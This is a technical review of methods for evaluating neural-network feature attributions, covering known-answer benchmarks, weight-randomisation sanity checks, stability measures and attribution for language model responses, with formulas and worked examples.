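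*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) derives the true feature importances from the rule that generated the labels. Each dataset has 20 features, of which only five or six matter. When the rule was linear, LIME's rank correlation with the true importances was 0.70, ahead of SHAP at 0.64 and integrated gradients at 0.56. When the rule multiplied features together, LIME came last with 0.23, against 0.47 for SHAP. Katakam's method, which filters the gradient before multiplying it by the input, led on both, with 0.71 and 0.53. The linear scores are better than they look, because 15 features in that dataset have a true importance of zero, and a method that gives them even slightly different scores can't exceed about 0.76.

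The benchmark assumes that the network learned the rule. But the training labels contained random noise, and the network still matched every one, so it must have learned something besides the rule. An explanation that credits an irrelevant feature could therefore describe the network accurately, yet the benchmark counts it as an error. Katakam leaves out misclassified test inputs for a similar reason, but a network can also predict the right class without using the rule.

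### Overlap scores and human-drawn boxes

For images, the known explanation is usually a region. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes containing 3 to 10 simple objects. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is the sphere. The background is plain grey and contains no useful information. The test never alters an image, so the out-of-distribution problem does not arise.

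An overlap score measures how well a heat map matches the region. Let G be the set of pixels in the region, rᵢ the non-negative relevance of pixel i, and K the number of pixels in G. Arras and colleagues use two scores:

relevance mass accuracy = (Σ over i in G of rᵢ) / (Σ over all i of rᵢ)

relevance rank accuracy = (number of the K most relevant pixels that lie in G) / K

The pointing game, an older score, measures only whether the most relevant pixel falls inside the object. Intersection over union turns the heat map into a region, then divides the area that region shares with the object by the total area the two cover.

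These scores can differ sharply for the same heat map. Suppose an object covers 10 of an image's 100 pixels, and a heat map gives a relevance of 5 to one object pixel, 1 to each of ten background pixels, and 0 to the rest. The heat map scores a hit in the pointing game, but its mass accuracy is 5/15, or 0.33, and its rank accuracy is 0.1.

On ordinary photographs, people usually draw the region as a box around the object. The overlap score then measures plausibility, because a heat map scores well when it highlights what a person considers relevant. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that miss a cow on a beach and label an empty green landscape as a herd of sheep. A faithful explanation of those predictions would highlight the background and score low. Photographers also tend to centre their subject, so a control explanation that always points to the middle of the image does well at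 the pointing game.

Synthetic scenes remove the misleading backgrounds, but the right explanation can still be ambiguous. For a question such as "How many objects are to the left of the grey cube?", the relevant region could be the cube alone or also include the objects being counted. Arras and colleagues therefore made three masks for each complex question, based on different assumptions. They also tried ten ways of combining the colour channels into one heat map and reported the best result for each method and score, so their results show what a method can achieve when tuned on the test itself.

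A mask also marks where the information is, but the model may use only part of that information. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) place circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class. They reasonably assume that the decision depends on the shape, because their networks are about 99% accurate. But a network could recognise a square from one corner. An attribution that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but have low similarity to a mask of the whole square.

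### Hand-built models

An evaluator can avoid guessing what a model learned by writing the model by hand. *ShapBPT* (2026) does this for photographs in which the object's outline is known. Its "ideal model" returns the fraction of the object's pixels that are still visible:

v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Every object pixel then has a Shapley value of 1/|G|, and every background pixel has a value of 0. The model isn't a neural network, so the test can't include Grad-CAM or similar methods.

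In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has one kind of behaviour that might confuse an attribution method. They compare this to unit testing in software. In one network, a category can cancel the effect of another feature, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In another, a value of zero is informative, as a heart rate of zero would be. The table shows the mean squared error between the actual and expected attributions, where lower is better.

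| Behaviour | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| A category changes a feature's weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Zero is meaningful | 11.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logical OR | 3.29 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

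Gradient times input fails on some inputs because it assigns zero to any feature whose value is zero. Gradient methods also fail when one feature cancels another in the hand-built network, because the hidden units saturate and the methods assign zero to both features. The same methods did better on networks that Lee and colleagues trained on these data. The error of integrated gradients fell from 0.18 to 0.06, perhaps because a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units.

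KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so their columns should be nearly the same. For logical OR, however, the error is 0.35 for KernelSHAP and 0.01 for Shapley sampling. A gap that large probably reflects poor estimation by KernelSHAP, not a weakness of Shapley values.

Even when the mechanism is known, there can be more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. Suppose a model multiplies salary by 3 for older applicants and by 1 for younger ones, and the reference is a younger applicant with no salary. An older applicant with a salary of 1 scores 3. Shapley values give 2 to salary and 1 to age, because age triples the salary's effect. Giving all 3 to salary is also defensible, and this appears to be the convention behind the third row, where the gradient methods are perfect and accurate Shapley values are not. Lee and colleagues derive their expected attributions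 by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so their answers depend on a removal rule too. The formula of the loan model with two guarantors is also fully known, yet attributions A and B are both reasonable.

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) leaves out any test for which two opposite explanations could both be right. The remaining tests, more than 20, check for patterns instead of exact numbers, such as whether two features that play identical roles get equal credit. Such tests are harder to dispute but less demanding, since many different attributions can satisfy the same pattern.

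Hand-built models are especially good at exposing faulty software. Lee and colleagues made a classifier in which some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they can't affect the class probabilities and should get no credit under any rule for dividing it. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network, gave these features a great deal of credit, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied one of DeepLIFT's normalisation steps in the wrong place. When they moved the step to where the method's inventors had specified it, the error fell to zero.

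### Removing parts of a synthetic bird

In a third design, researchers train an ordinary network, then edit its inputs cleanly to measure what it uses. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove the beak, they render the same scene without it, which leaves no grey patch. The training images also include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that fits what remains, so a bird without a beak is a normal input for the network.

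The main test of correctness compares two rankings of the five parts. One ranks them by the total attribution inside each part, and the other by how far the model score falls when that part alone goes missing:

score = 1/2 + (average rank correlation)/2

A perfect explanation scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found that all of them were weak on correctness. The methods often found the important areas but were unreliable about their relative importance. The ranking of methods also changed between networks. Among the methods that work on any of the networks, integrated gradients had the best average overall score, which also covers completeness and sensitivity to the class being explained.

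Clean removal deals with the out-of-distribution problem but not with redundancy. The 50 species were chosen at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so two or three parts will often be enough to identify one. Removing any single part may then have little effect. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. Their completeness score partly allows for redundancy, because one of its components accepts any set of parts sufficient to identify the species.

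### Extending part removal to tables and time series

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the bird design to other kinds of data. They define the importance of a component Sⱼ as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with Sⱼ removed)

where f is the model's output. They apply this to three kinds of data:

- **Images.** The birds become black-and-white silhouettes, and removing a part turns its pixels into background. Three species that differed from others only in colour drop out, which leaves 47.
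- **Time series.** A sequence of up to 1,251 numbers records the distance from the bird's centre to successive points on its outline. The evaluator removes a part from the image and then traces the outline again.
- **Tables.** Three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if 0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) exceeds 0.6. Here "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step.

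They tested nine methods, but only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on all three kinds of data. Two of the nine are versions of T-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series. Another, LORE, fits a decision tree to generated examples near the input. The main measure is similarity, Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ), where e is the attribution and g is the known correct explanation. Both are scaled to add up to 1, so identical distributions score 1.

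| Method | Tables | Time series | Images | Images, ranking measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | – | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| LORE | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | – | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | – | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| RISE | – | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.42 | – | – |
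| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – | – |

The ranking measure in the last column checks whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. LIME has the lowest similarity on images but the best ranking. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divided each image into segments, which separated the bird from the background. That separation is enough for a high ranking score, but high similarity also requires dividing the importance correctly among the parts. The three gradient-based methods lead on similarity by a small margin. Results varied so much between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, that the order of these three is not meaningful.

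The design almost guarantees the gradient's score of 0.98 on tables, so the score is not decisive. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the slope, so after scaling, the "correct" answer is nearly the gradient itself. Methods that measure contributions from a reference of zero measure a different quantity. We can easily calculate the difference if we treat the weighted sum of sines as the model score and take the input (0.9, 0.4, 0.4).

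| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of importance, one small step down | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Share of importance, exact Shapley values from zero | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The first feature contributes most of the score, but its sine curve is almost flat at 0.9, so a small step hardly changes the score. The similarity between the two rows is 0.52. Exact Shapley values would therefore score lower on this input than LIME's average of 0.56, which is the worst in the table. The tabular ranking reflects the size of the step more than the quality of the methods.

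On images, the right explanation scores each part by the effect of removing it alone, so it misses redundancy between parts, as the original bird test does. In the time series, removing a wing can also change the length of the outline, which would shift every later point to a different position in the sequence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the bird's centre fixed, which makes the distances comparable but doesn't obviously prevent the shift.

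KernelSHAP's image scores may reflect its small sample. It had only 25 samples per explanation, while LIME had 1,500 and RISE had 600 masks. It also had 25 samples on tables, but three features have only eight possible subsets, so sampling is unlikely to explain its score of 0.60 there. On time series, it treated every step as a separate feature and compared the input with a small set of typical sequences instead of a large sample. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest both choices as possible reasons for its similarity of 0.01.

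## Does the explanation change when the model changes, and hold steady when it does not?

If an attribution looks the same for an untrained network as for a trained one, it can't reflect what the trained network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two randomisation tests on this observation. Unlike known-answer tests, they don't require a known correct explanation for comparison, and they work on any network that the evaluator can retrain or fill with random weights.

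### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test, which Adebayo and colleagues call cascading randomisation, works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the attribution again.
3. Work back towards the input, randomising one more layer each time, until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new attribution is to the original.

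In a variant, the evaluator randomises a single layer and leaves the others intact, which isolates the attribution's dependence on that layer.

In the label test, the evaluator shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised the shuffled labels, which Adebayo and colleagues took to mean over 95% accuracy on the training set. This network can only guess on new images. The evaluator then compares its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the explanation of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have been explaining a link between the scan and the diagnosis.

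Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on a large ImageNet classifier and both tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more scattered regions |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Shape of the object remains, signs change | Shape of the object remains, signs change |
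| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also produced explanations that hardly changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the two guided methods fail this test and that nobody should use them for tasks such as debugging a model.

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the gradient passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions this procedure partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights. The result looks like a sensible explanation because it shows the object, as the output of an edge filter does.

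Gradient times input keeps the shape of the object for a simpler reason: the input is one of the two factors. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). Take two linear models with weights drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0. Their signed attributions have an expected correlation of 0, but if we drop the signs, it rises to about 0.58, because both maps are zero on every black pixel. The unsigned gradients alone have an expected correlation of 0.

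Whether integrated gradients passes the test therefore depends on the signs of its attributions. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied in 2018 that it passes if the evaluator keeps them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by the input and found that every method that didn't modify the gradients, including integrated gradients, produced different explanations when the model's weights were randomized.

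### The task can decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail this test even when its explanations are correct. An MNIST image contains only a white digit. A correct explanation of a trained classifier highlights the digit, and so might a correct explanation of an untrained network, since nothing else in the image could affect its output. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, because they often show a single centred object.

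In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the evaluator explains. Yona and Greenfeld correct for this by averaging over the tasks t that an image x could have come from:

effect of training = Σ over t of [e(x; trained on t) − e(x; random weights)] · P(t | x)

The original test includes only natural tasks, so a follow-up study added artificial ones in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image from an untrained one. In one task, about half of the images had half of the digit deleted, and a network was trained to recognise which images were intact. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on ordinary digits. In another task, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined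 the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both.

Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but the warning applies mainly to maps that look alike. One clear difference proves that a method's output depends on the weights, so guided backpropagation depends on the model. The test therefore no longer separates guided backpropagation from the plain gradient, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that it is too weak to distinguish between most methods.

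### Noise can pass, and a faithful explanation may have to stay similar

Evaluators also used the degree of change to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that this ranking conflicts with removal tests. On three ImageNet networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although these methods had ranked lower than the other three in the randomization test. Binder and several co-authors helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the arguments behind their explanation for the conflict.

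Part of the explanation is noise. Many evaluators compare the two maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM). For maps A and B, its main term within each patch is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. A map of pure noise has no covariance with anything, so it gets a nearly perfect score for change. Noise can also rescue a method that ignores the model. Suppose a method returns a fixed outline of the object plus fresh noise with three times the variance. Two of its maps have a correlation of only 0.25, even though no part of either depends on the weights. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

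Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful attribution gives the grass zero both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider two equal-sized groups of units that feed into one neuron through random weights. They prove that if one group is at least ten times as active as the other and its total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%.

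Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. Suppose a skip connection contributes 3x₁ to the score and the layer it bypasses contributes x₂. If randomising the layer turns x₂ into −x₂, the correct attribution at the input (1, 1) goes from (3, 1) to (3, −1), so the larger part has to stay the same. Binder and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-34, where randomising one late layer barely changed either the logits or the LRP maps, so a method that changed more would have been less faithful.

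They accept that explanations should change when the model's weights change, but would use the test only to check whether they change at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make a graded score more reliable. Their Smooth test addresses noise. It adds random noise to the input 50 times, averages the attributions, and only then compares the trained network with the randomised one:

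Smooth score = ρ(average of e(xᵢ), average of ê(xᵢ))

Here the xᵢ are the noisy copies, ê is the explanation of the randomised network, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. A lower score is better. The test also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that the lower layers no longer keep their learned features until the end.

The Efficient test drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the attribution becomes:

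Efficient score = [H(ê) − H(e)] / H(e), with H(e) = −Σ over bins b of p_b log p_b

where p_b is the fraction of the attribution values that fall in bin b of a histogram. Higher is better. Pure noise has about the same entropy H before and after, so it scores about 0 instead of coming close to a perfect score. The test also avoids the choice of layer order and needs only two attributions per image.

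Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad do noticeably worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The Efficient test placed guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 ranking. No method led on every task. In a check of the tests' reliability, at least one revised test beat the original in all 16 settings, though often narrowly, and no score exceeded 0.74 out of 1.

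Both revisions have weaknesses. Users see the noise in an attribution, so averaging it away tests a better explanation than the one they will get. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this, and also report that random attributions did not always come last on the Efficient test. The histogram also ignores which feature has which value. If randomisation changes an attribution from (5, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 5, 0, 0), the most important feature changes but the entropy stays the same, so the score is 0.

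Evaluators still use the simpler version. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies it to integrated gradients on a weather-forecasting network, randomising all weights at once with five seeds. It also compares each attribution with the input, which can show whether a similarity comes from the weather data rather than the model. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors.

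### What a pass establishes

Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test. A pass means the explanation depends on the weights. Faithfulness requires this, because an explanation that didn't depend on the weights would be the same for two networks that behave differently, and it can't be right about both.

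But an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong. A method that computes the gradient correctly but then swaps the two features would give a linear model with weights (3, 1) the attribution (1, 3). Its attributions would respond fully to randomizing the weights or shuffling the labels, yet they would misidentify the more important feature. Explanations can also respond to weights in ways that have little to do with the model's predictions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes work from 2019 in which researchers fine-tuned a network's weights to make its attributions misleading while trying to keep the network robust.

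If a method fails across several tasks, and the evaluator has kept the signs of the attribution scores, there is good reason to reject it. A pass is almost no reason to choose a method.

### How to measure stability

An explanation should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Stability tests keep the model fixed, change the input slightly, and measure how far the explanation moves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate:

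L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

This is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. When small continuous changes make no sense, as with categorical data, they take the maximum over nearby examples in the test set. Bhatt and colleagues use two measures that don't divide by the change in the input:

maximum sensitivity = max over x′ within r of x of D(e(x), e(x′))

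average sensitivity = average over x′ near x of D(e(x), e(x′))

D is a distance between explanations, and the model's output for x′ must be similar to its output for x. Lower values are better on all three measures. The maximum can depend on a single bad neighbour that a search may miss, while the average depends on how the evaluator draws the neighbours.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that methods which query the model on altered inputs, especially LIME, were less stable than gradient methods. They searched for nearby inputs with very different explanations, using 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which were slower to run. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum difference, so the true gap may be larger. Gradient methods could also be unstable. A classifier gave two nearly identical photographs of a bull mastiff probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307,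 but their saliency maps were very different.

An evaluator can improve stability by averaging. Yeh and colleagues prove that the maximum sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is no higher than the average of the original's maximum sensitivities over the same neighbourhood. For SmoothGrad, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound on the Lipschitz estimate:

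L ≤ (largest gradient of the model) / 2σ

where σ is the size of the added noise. Ten times as much noise makes the bound ten times lower for any model, whether or not the explanation still describes how the model behaves near the input.

### Fragile explanations or fragile networks?

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) provide the best-known evidence of instability in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They computed attributions for 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly, using gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They then changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, and kept only changes that left the predicted class the same. Some attacks searched for the change that would move the attribution furthest. In one case, the most important region moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the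 hardest of the three methods to attack.

Even random changes of 8 levels left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. This figure understates how stable the maps were, because the measure counts a complete miss when importance moves to a neighbouring pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. The deliberate attacks did alter it, which is a security concern if, for example, a doctor uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

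Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. When the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the gradient. They therefore think the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile, not because the methods are broken.

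The loan model illustrates this central objection to using stability as a measure of quality. Two applicants have the features (0.49, 0.5, 1) and (0.51, 0.5, 1). Their guarantors cover 99% and 101% of what the lender wants, and their scores are 1.39 and 1.40. The table also includes a constant explanation, which returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) for every applicant.

| Explanation | First applicant | Second applicant | Change per unit of input |
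|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (1, 1, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.4) | 71 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.49, 0.50, 0.40) | (0.505, 0.495, 0.40) | 0.79 |
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 0 |

Saliency is by far the least stable, but it gives the correct slopes on both sides of the lender's limit. The slope jumps at that limit, so any correct explanation of it must jump too. Integrated gradients changes little because each guarantor's contribution to the score changes little. The constant explanation is perfectly stable, but it gives both applicants the wrong slopes and would credit two guarantors to an applicant who had none.

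A randomisation test would reject the constant explanation, because that explanation stays the same whatever the model's weights are. Pure noise can pass a randomisation test, but it is very unstable, so a stability test would reject it. Using both kinds of test therefore excludes both of these useless explanations, whereas either kind alone can miss one.

How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation for debugging should include the model's erratic responses to background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data may prefer an explanation that is steadier than the model and leaves those responses out.

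### Measures that allow for changes in the model

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) compares the change in the explanation with a change in the model. It proposes three measures of the form

relative stability = max over nearby x′ of (proportional change in e) / (change in q)

where q is the input, the network's internal representation or its logits. Lower is more stable. Using proportional changes stops a method from scoring well just because its numbers are small. Dividing by the change in the logits excuses an explanation that moves when the output moves. But the two loan applicants' scores differ by only 0.01, so saliency still gets a very poor 141 on the output version, even though the slope really did change. The constant explanation gets a perfect 0 on all three.

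*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) mentions a narrower definition that requires stability only under small changes to unimportant features. This deals with the objection in principle, but the evaluator has to know which features are unimportant before testing the explanation.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, instead change which inputs count as similar. They point out that an image can look unchanged to a person and still be very different to the network. Adding random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to one image caused misclassification about half the time. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), compares only inputs with similar logits for the predicted class:

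OSR(x) = average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ over x′ with |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

A lower score is better. Producing these inputs requires training a separate generative network for each image. The tests of OSR covered digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained classifier for each. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both classifiers, while average sensitivity did not. On the colour photographs, for example, average sensitivity ranked integrated gradients last for the good classifier and fourth for the bad one.

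Kiourti and colleagues wanted a consistent order because they were trying to separate the method's weaknesses from the network's, but consistency doesn't show that the order is right. The formula doesn't rescale attributions, so a method that always produces small numbers will do well on any classifier. Their example images also allow the logit to differ by up to 5, enough to change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. A model can also give two inputs similar scores for different reasons. OSR would treat the two loan applicants as similar and penalise saliency for the difference between their explanations, while the constant explanation would again score 0. In Kiourti and colleagues' results, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation.

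The cleanest stability test changes the input and the model together so that the model's behaviour stays the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists this as the shift-invariance test and treats any change in the explanation as a fault. For example, the model 3x₁ + x₂ gives a score of 5 at the input (1, 2). Adding 10 to both features and subtracting 40 from the output leaves the score at 5 and the gradient at (3, 1), but changes gradient times input from (3, 2) to (33, 12). An engineer might make a similar adjustment when a sensor switches from Celsius to kelvins. Integrated gradients changes in the same way if its reference value stays at zero, but remains (3, 2) if the reference moves to 10 along with the data.

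## How are explanations of language model outputs compared?

The tests so far assume a model that takes a fixed list of features and returns one score. A language model takes text of any length and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before comparing explanations of a response, an evaluator has to choose a number to represent the response, how large a piece of the input counts as one feature, and what, if anything, to put in place of each removed piece.

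### Which score, and which pieces of text?

For one token, the model score is usually its logit or its probability given all the text before it. For a longer response, the evaluator takes the text the model actually wrote and calculates how probable the model finds it. With context C, question Q and response R = (r₁, …, r_T), the score is

log p(R | C, Q) = Σ over t of log p(r_t | C, Q, r₁, …, r_(t−1))

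The evaluator then alters the context and recalculates the score for the same response. To explain a single statement, the evaluator sums over only that statement's tokens and takes the earlier tokens as given, which can hide a source. For example, if a response names Canberra in its first and third sentences, removing the article that mentioned Canberra may hardly change the third sentence's score, because the model can copy the name from the first sentence.

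Measuring the probability of a fixed response also penalizes changes in wording. When a source is removed, the model might give the same answer in other words, but the probability of the original wording would still fall. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) adds a test in which the model writes a new response after the removal, and an automatic measure called BERTScore compares the meanings of the two responses. This test also works for commercial models that return text without probabilities.

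Tokens are the finest unit an explanation can score, but deleting one can leave a broken sentence. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) prefer sentences because a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a word on its own is often ambiguous (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*). For systems that answer from retrieved documents, the unit can be a paragraph or a whole document. Removing larger units leaves readable text, but the explanation can't show which words within them mattered.

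An evaluator can also avoid deleting anything. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the token's place in the prompt and average over everything that could have stood there:

aᵢ = log [ p(R | prompt) / Σ over tokens z of p(R | prompt with z at i) · p(z at i | rest of prompt) ]

Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the actual token and 0.1 with any other. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual token 10% likely, the average probability is 0.17 and the attribution is 1.55. If the rest of the prompt makes it 90% likely, the average is 0.73 and the attribution is 0.09. The response depends on the token equally in both cases, but the token's attribution is close to zero when it is predictable. Generative filling had the same problem with the snow behind the husky.

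### Soft masking

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual removal tests for text, use only the top few words and ignore how large their attributions are. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer version in 2024. They scale the attributions to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each one as the probability of keeping that token. A token that isn't kept has its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, set to zero. The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance:

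H(P, P′) = √( ½ · Σ over the vocabulary of (√p − √p′)² )

Let Δ₀ be this distance when every token is zeroed. Then

soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ_remove / Δ₀

where Δ_keep is the distance when each token stays with a probability equal to its attribution, and Δ_remove is the distance when each token disappears with that probability. Higher is better for both.

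Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that the attributions also determine how much text is kept. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the attributions, so a method with a higher average keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test. Both effects can improve the method's score even if it ranks the words badly. They measured this on film reviews with a Llama model. Grad-ELLM in the table is their own method, which combines gradients with attention weights. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking a token's representation inside the network.

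| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat six real methods, apparently because they kept at least about four times as many words. The evidence of bias is much weaker for comprehensiveness, where random scores removed the most words but got 0.005, about the same as most methods.

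Huang and Chan's correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) · Σ over i of sᵢ^α = π

Take a four-word text and two methods, P and Q.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
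| P with α = 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

Suppose the model relies equally on all four words, and sufficiency is the share of them that is kept. P then scores 0.5 and Q scores 0.3, although neither has identified a word that matters more than the others. Setting π to 0.3 leaves Q's attributions unchanged and squares P's, so the two methods tie. If the model instead relies only on word 1, the score is the probability of keeping that word. Q then leads P by 0.9 to 0.8 before the correction and by 0.9 to 0.64 after it, so the correction also makes a real difference easier to see.

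The evaluator repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. One weakness is that a method that gives zero to half the words can't reach a share above 0.5 unless someone adjusts the zeros, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. Although the masking is called soft, any single random draw still blanks out whole words, and Huang and Chan accept that the results may be unlike natural text.

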